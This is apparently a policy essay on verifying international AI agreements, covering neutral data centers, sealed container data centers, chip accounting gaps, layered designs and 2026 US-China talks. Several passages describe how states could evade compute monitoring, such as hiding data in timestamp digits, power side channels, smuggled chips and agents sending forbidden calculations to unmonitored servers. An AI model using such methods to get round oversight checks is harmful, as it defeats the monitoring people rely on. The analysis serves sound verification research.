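The location of the hardware matters because a state that leaves the agreement can seize whatever is on its territory. Under the basic scheme, the Prover keeps its data centers and loses little by leaving. At the neutral site, each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory to protect its secrets.

States could give each other more to lose by leaving the agreement. If the Verifier issued the licenses that keep the Prover's chips running, those chips might stop working when the Prover left. Few governments would welcome this arrangement, although two rivals might accept it if each issued the other's licenses. States could also divide the power to issue licenses among several parties, but if all of them had to agree, any one of them could block a license.

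Alternatively, rivals could gradually move some of their own AI computing to neutral data centers, each matching the other's steps. A state that left the arrangement would then lose those chips. This addresses the commitment problem more directly than the rest of the scheme, because it penalizes breaking a promise as well as exposing it.

### Movable data centers for militaries

Armed forces will not want a rival to know where their AI chips are. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest, as a highly speculative idea, building small data centers inside shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal a container at a shared facility, and the Prover could then take it anywhere. The hardware would use a network that hid its location to keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that its work followed the rules. If contact stopped for too long, the Prover would have to bring the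 container back for inspection.

The monitoring data might still reveal where a container was, so the Prover would have to examine and limit it carefully. Repairs would also be inconvenient, because each one could mean another trip to the shared facility. The Prover might prefer to include spare capacity instead of repairing broken chips.

The containers could make an agreement more stable if states used them only to run finished models and did all their training at large, known sites. If the agreement collapsed, an enemy could attack the training sites, but each side would probably keep some of its hidden military computing, so striking first would achieve less. This arrangement works only if both sides believe that running existing models can't shift power much between them. That has become harder to believe as developers have learned to get better answers from trained models by using more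 computing to run them.

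## Where others disagree about feasibility and timing

The time Harack expects verification to take depends on how secret the work is and how much new hardware the checks need.

| Goal | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Check commercial AI with existing confidential computing | Possible now | Harack |
| Design, build and install devices outside the AI chips | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
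| Put new features into AI chips and get those chips into wide use | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Check data center rules at full scale | Serious work must start at least a year ahead, perhaps a few years | Harack and colleagues |
| Build a robust system that could protect state secrets | A few years | Harack |

Several months is the best case for the devices alone. They would be of little use without a neutral data center, tests and inspectors, so the whole system takes much longer. All the longer estimates also assume that governments want the system. Harack and colleagues expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable without political will.

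They estimated "a few years" in July 2025, and Harack gave the same figure in April 2026. The count starts only when serious work does, so the unchanged estimate doesn't mean a deadline was missed, but nobody can turn it into a date.

### Can a state prove compliance without exposing itself?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states keep buying weapons when a mutual limit would save them money. Their answer is the transparency-security tradeoff. If the Verifier needs more information than the Prover can safely give, the two states can't agree on a limit. They tested this on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

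Harack and colleagues accept this theory but disagree with a later one, which Vaynman and Tristan Volpe set out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). It holds that the prospects for controlling a technology depend on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and a close inspection exposes a great deal when the technology is widespread. By this theory, AI is hard to control because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is deeply embedded.

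Harack and colleagues reply in a footnote that Vaynman and Volpe judged AI verification politically infeasible without examining privacy-preserving technology. With such tools, software could inspect the details while the Verifier learned only the result. This reply is good for questions that software can answer from records, such as whether a training run exceeded a compute limit. It is weaker for the distinction between military and civilian use, which is central to Vaynman and Volpe's theory. A model that schedules trucks can serve a supermarket or an army, and its training records may look the same in both cases. The states would first have to agree on what counts as military use, and then check how people use the model.

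Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities (2^20 = 1,048,576). A Verifier that could keep changing its tests might learn a lot about a secret model without seeing it, so the two states would have to limit the number of questions as well as inspect the code.

A trial between two governments that distrust each other, using data highly sensitive to one of them, would test the theory much better than OpenMined's demonstration between partners.

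### Would the security hold against a major power?

Researchers disagree little about the current state of security. Harack and colleagues knew of no civilian AI data center that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. They call the neutral data center "a major crux" for AI verification and admit that its security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Letting two rivals inspect the building makes those problems harder. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of work by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart also warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to widely used server processors defeated their confidential computing with inexpensive equipment.

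It is an open question whether a few years of work could fix this. Pessimists can point to the many ways data can escape. Someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second may be able to extract data from it even when confidential computing is on. A Prover could hide information in the last digits of timestamps, which a Verifier would normally dismiss as noise. Cutting the building off from outside networks would block many attacks, but the monitoring equipment still needs a way to report to both states. Harack and colleagues suggest signaling the final verdict with flags that observers could watch from outside.

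The optimists' best argument is that a neutral data center could be small, slow and devoted to one task. It could run a few tests a week with guards from both states watching every machine, whereas a commercial data center has to make money and serve customers over the internet. But it would also hold secrets from both sides, which would make it one of the most attractive buildings in the world to spies.

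The cryptography may also need replacing, because a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's public-key cryptography, including widely used digital signatures. The newer US post-quantum standards aim to resist such computers, and Harack and colleagues expect that designers could adapt their methods to quantum computers. Switching to the new standards is fairly easy for a system that nobody has built yet, but harder for chips already in use if their security depends on an older algorithm. A new standard also can't protect encrypted files that spies copied before the switch.

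Attack competitions could settle more of this disagreement than further argument could. Harack and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. The most useful bounties would give attackers physical access to the machines, because the state that hosts a data center will have the same access.

### Can checks on chips cover enough?

Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless verification system that covers 80% of a state's hardware and ask how much the other 20% should worry its rival. They say the answer depends on the purpose of the agreement.

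Even a 5% gap can be large. In the earlier example, a state with a million chips could not account for 50,000 of them. If these were Nvidia H100s, which can each do about 10^15 operations per second, and they ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they would perform 50,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. That is about 16 times the training compute above which European Union law presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Accounting for 95% of the chips would stop a state from moving most of its AI work to secret sites, but it would not rule out a single large secret model.

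Hiding the chips would take some effort, because with cooling and other equipment they might draw around 70 megawatts, which is hard to conceal at one site. If they were spread over 50 sites, each site would need only about 1.4 megawatts, and electricity records would reveal much less.

A state could get uncounted chips by making them in secret or by smuggling them. American prosecutors have brought several cases since 2025 over Nvidia chips smuggled to China, so any register of chips would probably start out incomplete. States would also have to decide whether to count older chips and powerful gaming cards. Counting the gaming cards would add what Harack and colleagues call "a staggering number of chips".

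A state can also use chips in another country over the internet. CNAS's *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on this kind of remote access on November 16, 2026. An agreement that counted only the chips on each state's own territory would have the same gap that the rule tries to close.

Training a model across many sites helps cheats, but it may help inspectors too. Calculations in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, first published in 2024, indicate that running a finished model requires very little data to pass between groups of chips, and that efficient training over slow connections is a real possibility. Cheats could therefore use slow connections, but inspectors could also restrict a site to them and record all the traffic without harming legitimate work.

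Commitments could help inspectors connect the pieces of a scattered project. If one job produces a set of weights and another starts from it, both records will contain the same commitment, a short string computed from the weights. A cheater could alter the weights slightly to change the string, but the second job would then start from weights of unknown origin, which the rules could forbid. This only works if every piece runs on monitored chips.

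The checks come too late for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Creating one of the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars when Harack and colleagues wrote, but someone with a downloaded copy could modify it for thousands on ordinary hardware. Their best answer is to control which models developers create. They also suggest that keeping dangerous material out of the training data might make a model safe to release, but they don't know whether this would work for current models. An agreement could therefore stop a future release but not recall an earlier one, and it would protect less as downloadable models improved.

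AI agents that use the internet may be the most serious gap, because they have become a normal way to use AI. Harack and colleagues say their scheme cannot verify agents' work on its own and that the problems may be impossible to solve. The hardware could record every message an agent sends and receives, but not what happens on the computer at the other end. An agent might send a forbidden calculation to an unmonitored server and collect only the answer. States could require sensitive work to use only tools inside the inspected site, such as a stored copy of the web, but this would make agents much less useful, so governments would probably resist it.

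Exercises in which one team tries to hide chips or a training run and another tries to find them would help resolve these disagreements. The results would show how large a violation inspectors can miss, and governments could then decide whether a violation of that size matters.

### Which design is best?

Researchers who favor verification disagree about how much to rely on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Harack and colleagues also want overlapping checks and say that states could set up those that rely on people comparatively quickly. But they consider such checks too unreliable to support an agreement on their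 own, partly because a state can choose loyal staff.

One argument for more layers is that a violation must escape all of them. If it had an even chance of escaping each layer, and the layers were independent, it would escape two layers 25% of the time and all six less than 2% of the time. A government that controls the building, the staff and the police might defeat several layers at once, so the real benefit would be smaller. Still, the human layers seem worth having, because a secret site full of undeclared chips produces no commitments, and an employee may be the only person willing to reveal it.

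Aidan O'Gara and colleagues put more weight on the hardware itself in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Their mechanisms could report how much compute a developer used, how it arranged its chips and where they were, and could also enforce rules. O'Gara and colleagues treat many implementation questions as open. Location reports would help catch smugglers, but a military would refuse to provide them. For an agreement between rivals, devices outside the chip look more promising, since both sides can examine them. Chip features seem better suited to export controls, where the country that designs the chip also makes the rules and the customer's trust matters less.

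Scher and Thiergart, who rate many individual measures by difficulty, consider it highly feasible, within one to two years, to keep AI data centers separate from other computing. Inspectors could then learn something from a site's total power use, which would reveal little if other power-hungry machines shared the building. Such crude checks would be particularly valuable under an agreement to halt AI development, one of the possibilities that MIRI considers, because inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off more easily than they can confirm that millions of busy chips are doing only permitted work. But a halt is far more drastic, so fewer governments would sign such an agreement.

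*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies enforcement mechanisms alongside verification, whereas Harack and colleagues leave most enforcement aside. Considering the two together makes sense, because a state that can respond quickly to cheating may accept less certain checks. Classification can't show which design works best, though. To find out, engineers would have to install rival systems on the same machines, have the same attackers target them, and compare what each system missed and how much it slowed the work.

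### Do governments want it?

The United States and China began talking about AI more regularly in 2026. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September. At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled more AI talks for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs from the summit, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

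Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. But Trump said that day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

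An incident channel needs almost none of the equipment that Harack wants, because it relies on each government to report honestly. It could still help technical officials start working together, as American and Soviet engineers once did on nuclear verification.

The new American rule on remote access, however, came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted fresh chip curbs among the threats to the improved US-China relationship. Such controls may help verification by making governments keep better track of chips, which Harack and colleagues recommend as an early step. But they also give China more reason to build a separate chip industry, which would weaken the supply chokepoints that make counting chips practical.

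Work on prototypes has advanced since July 2025, but only on a small scale. Amodo's pilot monitors a single rack, and in April 2026 Harack still described the neutral data center as something to be built. Amodo reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures at AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton urges the British government to invest early in verification, as it did in the AI Security Institute, which was the only non-American government body to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

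Harack thinks commercial demand will help pay for verification. A company could use one system to prove to customers, regulators and foreign governments that it follows their rules, and a country that imports AI could get proof that a foreign service keeps none of its data. This demand could well pay for the first stage. But most customers want protection from criminals and competitors, and few will pay for a system that could withstand the Chinese or American intelligence services. Governments would have to fund that level of security. A jointly funded test site would be better evidence of political will than another summit statement, because each side would have to spend money and let the other's engineers inside.
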